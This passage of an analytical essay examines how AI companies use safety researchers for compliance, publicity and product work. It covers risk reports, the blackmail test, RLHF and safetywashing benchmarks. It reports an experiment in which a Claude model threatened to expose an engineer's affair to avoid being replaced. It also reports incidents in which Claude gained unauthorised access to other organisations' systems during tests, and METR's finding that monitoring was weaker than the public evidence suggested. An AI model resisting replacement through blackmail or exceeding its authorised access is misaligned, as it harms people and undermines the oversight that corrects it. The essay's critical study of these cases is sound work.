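Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion about legal duties in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), based on interviews with corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. Privacy officers had the most influence in the United States and Germany. American regulators enforced a broad standard that kept changing, and state laws required companies to tell customers about data breaches. Executives could not meet such a standard by filling in forms, so they needed someone senior who could judge what regulators and customers would tolerate.

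Edelman thought that vague laws let companies get away with empty procedures, while Bamberger and Mulligan found that vague laws could give privacy officers power. The difference may be due to how easily outsiders can see a failure. A grievance procedure can fail employees for years without attracting attention, but a company that would have to tell a million customers about a stolen database has good reason to listen to its privacy officer beforehand. If this is right, laws that force AI companies to report dangerous incidents will strengthen their safety staff's standing more than laws that require them to publish a framework.

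### What the rules require

By December 2026, four sets of rules were creating most of the new deadlines for safety staff at the large American AI companies.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main work for safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, whose duties for these models began in August 2025 | A safety framework, a report on each of the most advanced models with regular updates, outside evaluations in many cases, and incident reports |
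| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | A public framework, a report with each new model, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | A public framework much like California's, and incident reports within 72 hours |
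| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitments from September 29, 2026 | An internal safety team and an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 |

The paperwork overlaps a good deal. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the information expected in quarterly reports to California and in reports under the European code. A company can therefore assess a model once and use the results in several reports, which avoids repeating experiments. But the reports have different due dates and readers, and someone who understands the results still has to check each version.

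Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. This extends the idea of separate jobs to documents, so lawyers can maintain the text the law requires while safety staff revise the more ambitious voluntary policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, described the compliance framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended both the framework and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility.

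Safety leads could cite a less noticed part of the European code in budget meetings. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. However, the promise is about managing the risks of particular models, so a company could keep it in full while its long-term research shrank.

The White House accord has the nearest deadline. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A company with few safety staff may have to hire some. One that already employs alignment researchers could quickly meet the requirement for a safety team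 by naming them as its members. Those researchers will often also be the people best able to answer the auditors' questions.

The state rules may change. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, leaked in autumn 2026, would have replaced significant parts of state law, according to Mowshowitz. Such a change could spare safety staff some duplicate filings, but they would also have to rewrite documents they had just finished.

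### What a risk report establishes

If risk reports gave strong assurance that a company's models were safe, they would justify many hours of researchers' time. The best test of this so far is METR's series of outside reviews of Anthropic's reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined the company's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

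METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could therefore have reached the right conclusion about the overall risk while placing too much confidence in the monitoring.

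METR has come to similarly mixed verdicts on automated research, which people fear could speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think that Anthropic's February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, after a review with much more access to private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is supposed to settle in advance when a company must act, but here two groups of specialists could disagree about whether a model had reached it after looking at much the same evidence.

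Each round of review also makes more work for the people at the company who can answer technical objections and decide what to change. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version it received on March 3.

Some of this work has unplanned safety benefits. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found a fourth incident in August, in a batch of transcripts that the original search had missed. They came across the batch while preparing material for METR, an outside reviewer. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and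 found no other case as serious.

Outsiders also learn things they would not otherwise know. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, works through all 186 pages of the August report and disagrees with several of its main arguments. He was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed mistakes it could have kept quiet about. He also expects companies to rewrite their thresholds when a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, which is a reason to value the disclosures more than the formal verdict.

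Auditors will find the arguments in these reports hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Until they do, an auditor can give a safety team credit for punctual and complete documents but has much less basis for judging whether the evidence is good.

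METR agreed with Anthropic in October because capabilities were limited, but that argument for safety holds only while they stay limited. As models improve, the case will have to rest on the safeguards and on evidence that the models are aligned, and METR found that evidence far from adequate. More careful drafting won't improve the evidence. Companies need better ways to detect misalignment, and safety researchers need time to develop them, but teams postpone this kind of research when a report is due.

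## Public relations: when research serves the company's reputation

Public-relations work is mainly meant to improve how customers, officials, recruits or the public see the company. Some of it takes researchers' time, as compliance does, because interviews and briefings fill hours that would have gone to experiments. But executives can also use research to improve the company's reputation without reducing the time spent on it, by favouring topics that are likely to make the company look good or holding back results that make it look bad. Counting researchers' hours would not reveal this problem, because they still do research all week.

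An outsider who reads only a company's published papers cannot tell whether it chose favourable topics or withheld unfavourable results. In a hypothetical example, safety teams at two companies each finish 40 studies. At the first, 20 studies are favourable to the company and 20 are unfavourable. Managers release 18 of the favourable studies but only 6 of the others, so 75 percent of the 24 published papers are favourable. The second company steers its team towards questions more likely to produce favourable results, gets 30 favourable studies and publishes all 40, so 75 percent of its papers are also favourable.

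Seeing the difference would require a list of the studies each team proposed, started and finished. Medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. AI companies keep no such public register, so most of the evidence comes from former employees, leaked memos and journalists.

### Choosing what to study

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) gives the most detailed account of a company steering its researchers' topics. It follows Facebook's Responsible AI team, which began in April 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had taken personal data from tens of millions of users. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start the team, which would examine how Facebook's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero Candela had already spread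 machine learning through the company's products.

The team began with five people and a wide range of ideas. One was to reduce polarisation by identifying comments that expressed extreme views and hiding them by default. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow, and many of the ideas were never carried out.

In late August 2018 President Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook of bias against conservatives. Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's creation and asked what the team knew about bias in algorithms. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team got more money and people. It built Fairness Flow, a tool that measures whether a model is equally accurate for different groups of users. The team never received a mandate to change the recommendation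 systems that spread misinformation, although a former researcher told Hao that "study after study" had found that models built to maximise engagement increased polarisation.

Hao argues that executives favoured work on bias because it could help the company avoid regulation that might slow its growth. Facebook disputes this. A spokesperson said the company built the team "because it was the right thing to do", and that it spread work on misinformation among the teams with the relevant expertise. Hao went through the company's list of those efforts and found no team with a mandate to fix the recommendation systems. Schroepfer had earlier told her that a dedicated central team was the best way to handle an important but poorly defined problem.

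The timing is good evidence that political pressure changed the team's priorities, but weaker evidence that the new topic was a bad choice. Facebook had measured almost none of the thousands of models it used for bias, and the US housing department soon alleged that the company's advertising algorithms discriminated illegally. Someone who cared only about the team's original mandate might also have started with bias. But that does not explain why, more than two years later, the team still had no mandate to work on recommendations. Bias was always part of the team's broad mandate, so this is a doubtful case of co-optation, even though the company decided which part of the mandate the team pursued.

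Hao reports that pay and performance reviews at Facebook depended on finishing projects, so staff learned to drop the ones that executives resisted, even without being told to. Executives did push a system for predicting whether someone was about to commit suicide on live video, which required no change to how Facebook ranked posts. A former researcher called it "more of a PR stunt", because a few seconds of video contain very little information. Facebook replied that the team had since identified people at risk and increased the number of welfare checks, but it released no figures on accuracy.

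To make a similar case about an alignment team, an outsider would need to see its rejected proposals as well as its papers. If, over several rounds of funding, projects that might delay a release kept losing to equally promising ones that could not, that would be fairly strong evidence. A list of papers with positive results would be weaker evidence, since the team may be good at the problems it has chosen.

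### Holding back results

The best evidence that a company suppresses unwelcome findings would be a finished paper, the comments of the people who blocked it, and a more flattering paper with similar faults that the same people approved. Outsiders almost never see all three.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. The paper warned about the models' energy use, the prejudices they absorb from training text, and the ease with which readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and set conditions for staying. In December Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had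 fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said it was submitted a day before it was due, when reviewers needed two weeks. Members of Gebru's team replied that reviewers often cleared papers at shorter notice. A rule that managers enforce only against critical papers works as a ban on criticism, so whether Google usually enforced the deadline matters more than whether the paper had gaps. Reuters reported the same month that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics and had asked researchers in at least three cases not to present its technology in a negative light. The paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it.

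There is less evidence to examine from the dispute at OpenAI five years later. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which reproduces the opening of the WIRED article, attributes this claim to four anonymous sources. They said the reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham's in September. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. He declined to comment to WIRED.

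Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the concerns in an internal memo. He wrote that the company should discuss hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution" because it also put AI into the world, so people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. He said it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. Company spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the team had expanded its work since OpenAI hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that its analysis covered "where societal impacts or disruptions may arise" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, 2025).

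Kwon's memo could mean that OpenAI should do more about the problems its economists find, or that it shouldn't publish findings about a problem until it has an answer. The second rule would be manageable in economics, where a study of layoffs can end with a proposal for retraining. It would do far more harm in alignment research, where the most important findings may be about failures that nobody yet knows how to fix.

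OpenAI has kept publishing on job losses. In *The “How” and “Why”*, its economic research team lists layoffs among the effects it studies. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* cautions against both "overstating immediate disruption" and underestimating the long-run impact. The study found that 18 percent of American jobs were at relatively higher risk in the near term, and Morningstar presented it as a reply to gloomier forecasts. These publications are evidence that OpenAI has not banned the topic, but they do little to answer Cunningham's complaint, because an advocacy arm would also publish on job losses, in the most reassuring way the data allowed.

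This was economic research, so it is only an imperfect analogy for alignment research. A company that sells a model needs to know whether the model deceives its users, even if it would rather not tell anyone. It has less need to know how many people the model will put out of work. If a company does not want to publish the findings, it will therefore probably keep paying for alignment research but lose interest in economic research.

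Some former staff who worked closer to safety also found it hard to publish. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and then advised its executives and board on their readiness for AI that could match people at most work. He left in October 2024, after more than six years, and explained why in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not publish on all the topics he cared about. He also wanted to be less biased and to work on problems that affected the whole industry. He had already told the executives and the board a good deal about what OpenAI needed to do, and thought he could do more from outside to help the rest of the world prepare.

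Brundage considered some limits on publication reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but said that for him they "have become too much". He was not accusing the company of censorship. He also thought that working outside a company was more often the better choice for policy research than for safety and security work. He gave several reasons for leaving and would not rank them, so his exit is stronger evidence that the rules had tightened than that they alone made him leave. His team broke up when he left. Its economic research group moved to the new chief economist, and Cunningham later quit that group.

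Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, was blunter. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish about the risks of very advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered fit to publish. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI agreed "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. Kokotajlo's account is hard to check because he named no blocked paper, but it gets some support from the fact that three people who left at different times and for partly different reasons said much the same thing.

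In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of research papers to protect its lead in AI, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Berkowitz writes in a blog summary that the delay applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. He also reports DeepMind's reply that the changes tell researchers early on what they can publish, which saves them wasted effort, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

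Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* is mostly about trade secrets, and a company can have good reason to keep a training method from its competitors. But researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly. Such a paper would give competitors little to copy, but customers might learn a good deal from it. The same researchers said that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, DeepMind may also have wanted to avoid a public quarrel in which each company's researchers exposed the other's faults.

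A six-month delay also makes safety research less useful. When a company releases a new model every couple of months, a paper about a flaw in one model may appear after the company has replaced it, and other developers will have gone six months without the warning.

Protecting trade secrets and protecting reputation have become harder to tell apart now that companies invite outsiders to check their work. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the company should not edit outside evaluators' main findings before publication, and OpenAI took a similar position within days. Yet *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two people interviewed by Reuters who said that, until at least October 5, both companies were asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets.

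Anthropic replied that the evaluators it already knew chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. Firms new to its models must at first let Anthropic review and approve what they write. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential details, not to approve everything, and that evaluators were free to disclose any large cuts. METR obtained the same permission to disclose cuts from Anthropic. This is an easy way to limit abuse, because readers who know that a company has cut a passage can ask about it.

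Staff researchers are in a weaker position. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports their warning that this could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts. OpenAI denies retaliating and says an internal investigation found that the three had mishandled sensitive information. They dispute the circumstances. Whoever is right, researchers who are unsure what the company counts as sensitive now have a strong reason to be very cautious about what they share. If they decide not to write a paper, there will be no record of the company refusing to publish it.

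### Safety staff as spokespeople

Safety researchers make persuasive spokespeople because listeners assume their first loyalty is to safety. Facebook's communications director, Ari Entin, offered Hao a closer look at the company's AI work and was happy for her to focus on Quiñonero. Entin sat in on the video calls, and when Hao tried to ask about misinformation, he and Quiñonero kept returning to bias. A month after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, she asked Quiñonero what part Facebook had played in it, and he first talked about diversity in the AI teams. When she pressed him on whether the algorithms had worsened the spread of lies and hate, he said, "Honest to God. I don't know."

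To judge whether someone has become a company mouthpiece, it would be more useful to know how they spent their time over a year, what talking points the press office gave them, and whether they ever said something the company disliked and kept their job than to know only that they appeared in public. For a whole team, it would also help to know whether its research continued while its leaders were travelling.

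Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, is unusual because publicizing its findings has been an explicit part of its job. *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) describes a team of about 15 researchers that belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, a co-founder, while Anthropic's other safety teams reported to technical leaders. The month before the article, the team had started its own blog, with posts on nuclear proliferation and on an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine business. One of its researchers had also just given a talk at DEF CON, a large hacker convention.

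Several outsiders told Goldman that this was good for business. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer, said that companies known for safety help write the rules and win access to the most valuable contracts. Jen Weedon, who studies red teams at Columbia University, said the team's place under policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed "how security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Clark called the placement "very intentional". He expected the work to eventually lead to a much larger market for AI, but said its main purpose was to learn about safety.

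The team also ran thousands of tests, which a publicity department could not have done, and its results led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. A team with a stated duty to publicise its findings does not lose its mandate by doing so, according to the four conditions for co-optation. It would begin to lose its mandate if it narrowed its testing to what would make a good talk.

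In March 2026 Anthropic moved the red team into the new Anthropic Institute, together with its groups for economic research and for studying how people use AI. The Institute started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder. Clark leads it, and Anthropic says its goal is to "tell the world what we're learning". A separate public policy team, with its own head, handles the company's lobbying priorities, such as export controls and infrastructure. This division is sensible because researchers who don't answer to the lobbyists can more easily publish work that the lobbyists would find awkward. But research leaders can still speak for the company's positions. Logan Graham, who leads the red team, called on television for safety standards across the industry, as Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* reports.

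A company that often puts its safety staff in front of the public can erode the trust that makes them useful. Brundage noticed that people often dismiss claims about the speed of AI progress as hype when they come from industry, and he looked forward to making such claims independently. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has accused Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety". People who share that suspicion will discount the company's warnings even when they are true.

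### The blackmail experiment

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card, and one test in it made headlines around the world. Researchers had placed the model in a fictional company and let it read emails showing that an engineer was having an affair and was about to replace the model with another system. In most runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" because the scenario left the model no real options except to accept its replacement or try blackmail. Anthropic reported that the model generally preferred ethical ways to protect itself when it had them.

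A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told Gideon Lewis-Kraus of the New Yorker that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The results were meant to be "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk that an AI system might act against its makers' wishes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

By that account, the researchers designed the experiment for its effect on an audience. The experiment also suited Anthropic, which presents itself as the AI developer that takes danger most seriously. A frightening result about its own model supports that image and implies that the model is capable enough to be dangerous. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Amodei of using safety to scare lawmakers into rules that would hurt Anthropic's rivals. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". If Huang were right, the blackmail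 test would be nearly ideal for that kind of lobbying.

It can be defended as safety work. If alignment researchers believe that a future system could do great harm, and that laws could reduce the risk, then showing lawmakers the problem is part of their job. Epidemiologists also choose vivid examples when they brief ministers. The experiment was informative as well, since researchers did not know beforehand what the model would do. Anthropic followed it with a study of 16 models from several developers, and Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, notes the company's emphasis that the problem was not unique to Claude. This was the finding that other developers most needed to hear, though it could also sound like a company spreading the blame. A year later Anthropic published an explanation of what had caused the behaviour, which The Next Web (2026) found plausible but perhaps incomplete.

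What people conclude from a test matters more than how contrived it was. One example is enough to prove that a model can resort to blackmail, and a researcher who uses it to make that point is warning people, even if the scenario is far-fetched. But one example is almost no evidence of how often a model would do so in an ordinary office, which would take a large sample of ordinary situations to estimate. Researchers who let an audience believe the result shows how common the behavior is are misleading them, even if their concern is sincere.

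Bad news about a product's dangers can be good publicity for its power, so publishing it doesn't necessarily show that a company is being honest. Bad news about the company's own conduct is more convincing evidence of honesty. When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, it was admitting that its supervision had failed, which does not attract customers. The blackmail result falls somewhere between the two, because it exposed a fault in the model's behaviour but made nobody at Anthropic look careless.

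Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, suggested a harder test to Goldman, which is whether the company will put its business second when its own policy team raises a legitimate concern. Applied to a company's warnings, the test is whether a company that has frightened officials then supports rules that would slow its own releases, rather than only rules it already meets or rules that fall mainly on its rivals. An article in Fortune (2025) also raised the possibility that the backlash to the publicity would discourage other AI companies from being as open.

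On balance, the blackmail experiment looks like alignment research that its designers shaped for an audience, with an easily foreseeable benefit to Anthropic's reputation. It took nobody away from the team's mandate, and someone who cared only about that mandate could well have chosen to run it. Nobody has made public whether Anthropic would have described the test as prominently if the model had calmly accepted its replacement, or what its staff told policymakers. Either fact could change this judgement. Officials who heard only that Claude blackmails engineers could not weigh the warning, because they also needed to know that the test gave the model only two choices.

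## Capabilities and product work: when safety methods make better products

Capabilities work makes AI systems more able or more useful. A safety researcher's move into it is much harder to see than a move from experiments to system cards or conferences, because the same technique can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Someone who trains a model to be honest in January and charming in June may use the same code for both. Timesheets and organisation charts would not record the change, and the researcher may not notice it either.

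The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Alignment researchers developed the method for language models, and it became a standard way of turning those models into commercial assistants.

### How the method works

After its initial training, a language model simply continues text. If someone asks it a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI's alignment team tried to fix this in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). They called the new models InstructGPT and trained them in three steps:

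1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model then gave several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts from customers, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to earn higher scores.

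The reward model learns by predicting the contractors' choices. If it gives two answers the scores *a* and *b*, it predicts that a contractor will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the rankings as closely as possible. In the third step the researchers also penalise the language model for drifting too far from its behaviour after the first step, because it might otherwise find strange answers that score well but aren't good.

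In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the choice of prompts and the instructions to the people who rank the answers determine what the model is trained to do. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the goal is safety. For InstructGPT, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. With different instructions, the same system would train a model to be brief, or to keep people chatting for longer.

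The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT was also more truthful. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

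InstructGPT wrote fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but not when the prompt left out that request. When the prompt asked for toxic answers, InstructGPT's were much more toxic than GPT-3's. Customers were paying for models that did what they asked, but Ouyang and colleagues call this obedience perhaps their models' greatest limitation, since in most cases the models complied even if doing so could cause harm.

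Training the largest InstructGPT model also took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3, and the researchers concluded that spending more on alignment was more cost-effective for their customers' tasks than training larger models. They meant this as a lesson for alignment research, where cost matters because companies may not adopt a safety method that makes their models worse or much more expensive. But an executive with no interest in safety could have approved the same spending for commercial reasons.

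### Christiano and his critics

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He writes that he saw the method as a first step. Later proposals for supervising very capable systems, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, also need a model that learns from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that even the basic version was impractical, so they had little interest in how it would fail. Building it would show whether they were right and give alignment researchers practice in making their ideas work.

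His account also shows how research turns into product work without an order from above. Christiano's team polished its results until they seemed ready for production. Some members began applying them there and became a separate team, which later made InstructGPT. They were still pursuing their mandate of making models do what people intend. Their research had succeeded, and the next useful step was to improve a product with it.

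ChatGPT came out in November 2022, ten months after InstructGPT, and an estimated 100 million people were using it by January. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument took place, thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

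Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and had made it much easier to try, and the public had not noticed how far models had improved since GPT-3. He thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations, just the first of the three steps. Habryka doubted this. Earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said offensive things, and he thought RLHF gave a company much finer control over what a chatbot would refuse to say.

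The InstructGPT results can't settle the question, because the famous comparison is with a GPT-3 that had been through none of the three steps, and imitation accounts for part of the improvement. Two later comparisons come closer. OpenAI trained one version of its next model to imitate highly rated answers and another with RLHF, and Christiano had seen tests in which the RLHF version was only modestly better, though the two may have differed in other ways. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users soon after its launch in February 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as some outsiders guessed, it was a vivid example of what customers get without the method. One reply in the discussion was that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since other models trained without RLHF repeated themselves less.

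Christiano and Habryka were closer on the size of the effect than their opening comments suggest. Christiano's best guess was that the release of ChatGPT had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka's was nearer to 8 to 16. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit, so on his figures it shortened the time the world had to prepare by a month or two. Christiano estimated that his own work at OpenAI had shortened it by a few days. All these numbers are guesses, but they show that both men thought there was some commercial effect and disagreed about its size.

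Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, alignment researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if they wouldn't have, the researchers gave them a valuable product. Christiano answered that most science makes a difference by doing something sooner, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. This is fair, but it makes his defence depend on what alignment researchers did with the extra time. He concedes that the follow-up work on debate and similar methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so for several years the early start brought less of the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

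Christiano thinks only some research on RLHF counts as alignment research. He wants each project to include an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as a model that knows something and doesn't tell its users, or a task on which human judges can't recognise a good answer. By that standard, making a chatbot more pleasant on tasks its users can easily judge is product work, even if a safety team does it.

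### Safety scores that rise with capability

Outsiders often use scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to judge whether a company's safety research has made its models safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* how many of these scores would rise anyway as models became more capable.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of test scores along which the models differ most. That combination captured about 71 percent of the variation between models, so it serves as a rough overall measure of ability. They then ranked the models by this measure and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two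 rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising capable AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
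| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −67% |

For comparison, tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 68 percent with one another. MT-Bench, which measures roughly what RLHF trains a model to do, therefore resembled these tests at least as much as they resembled each other.

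Benchmarks like this make safetywashing easy, and Ren and colleagues accuse Google DeepMind of something close to it. The company reported a high score on one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, but the benchmark's designers had included that part only as a reading exercise to compare with the real test. Scores on that part had a 77 percent correlation with model ability.

But a high correlation does not prove that a particular improvement is fake. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, has a correlation of more than 95 percent with accuracy across different models. It can still isolate a real improvement in calibration when researchers compare two ways of adjusting the same model. Similarly, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, and a larger model can't explain the gain because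 the two were the same size.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the property is unimportant, either. It is good that more capable models repeat fewer myths; the finding implies only that a safety team can't take much credit for it. *Safetywashing* also treats the data sets used in research on supervising capable AI as if a model's raw score were the goal. Many of those experiments instead use difficult questions to test whether a weaker judge can reach the right answer with help.

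The companies with the most computing power may also employ the most safety staff, whose work would raise both scores. That could explain part of the correlations but not all of them, because for several benchmarks the pattern was similar in models before any chat training, when safety staff had done much less to shape their behaviour.

A low correlation with ability shows that a benchmark measures something else, but not that it measures safety. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would also have a correlation near zero. Negative correlations are more useful for deciding where to put researchers. Flattery got worse as chat models improved, so a company that relies on general progress to fix the problem can expect more of it.

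The 26 models are very old, and the figures for current models may differ. Researchers can test the question more directly by changing a model and measuring both its safety and its ability. In 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had done this for ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. Their methods improved safety scores while the model's ability stayed the same. The best method for deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate test with long conversations. So safety training can improve safety in ways that ordinary progress in ability does not.

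*Safetywashing* separates safety from ability, but customers will also pay more for a model that lies to them less, even if it is no better at mathematics. A research project could therefore pass every test in the paper and still be the one a sales department would choose because it is good for business.

### What companies have reason to fund

If some safety projects help the business more than others, companies will probably favour those projects. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looks for this pattern in 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each type of research, it considers whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its systems more useful.

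Improving human feedback, the field that includes RLHF, was the largest category, with 31 papers. According to the analysis, the field's biggest benefit to companies is usefulness, and companies will prefer the parts that already work, such as RLHF, to speculative methods like debate. If so, a company could keep or increase its spending on "human feedback" while dropping the speculative work for which Christiano developed RLHF.

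Three types of research had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

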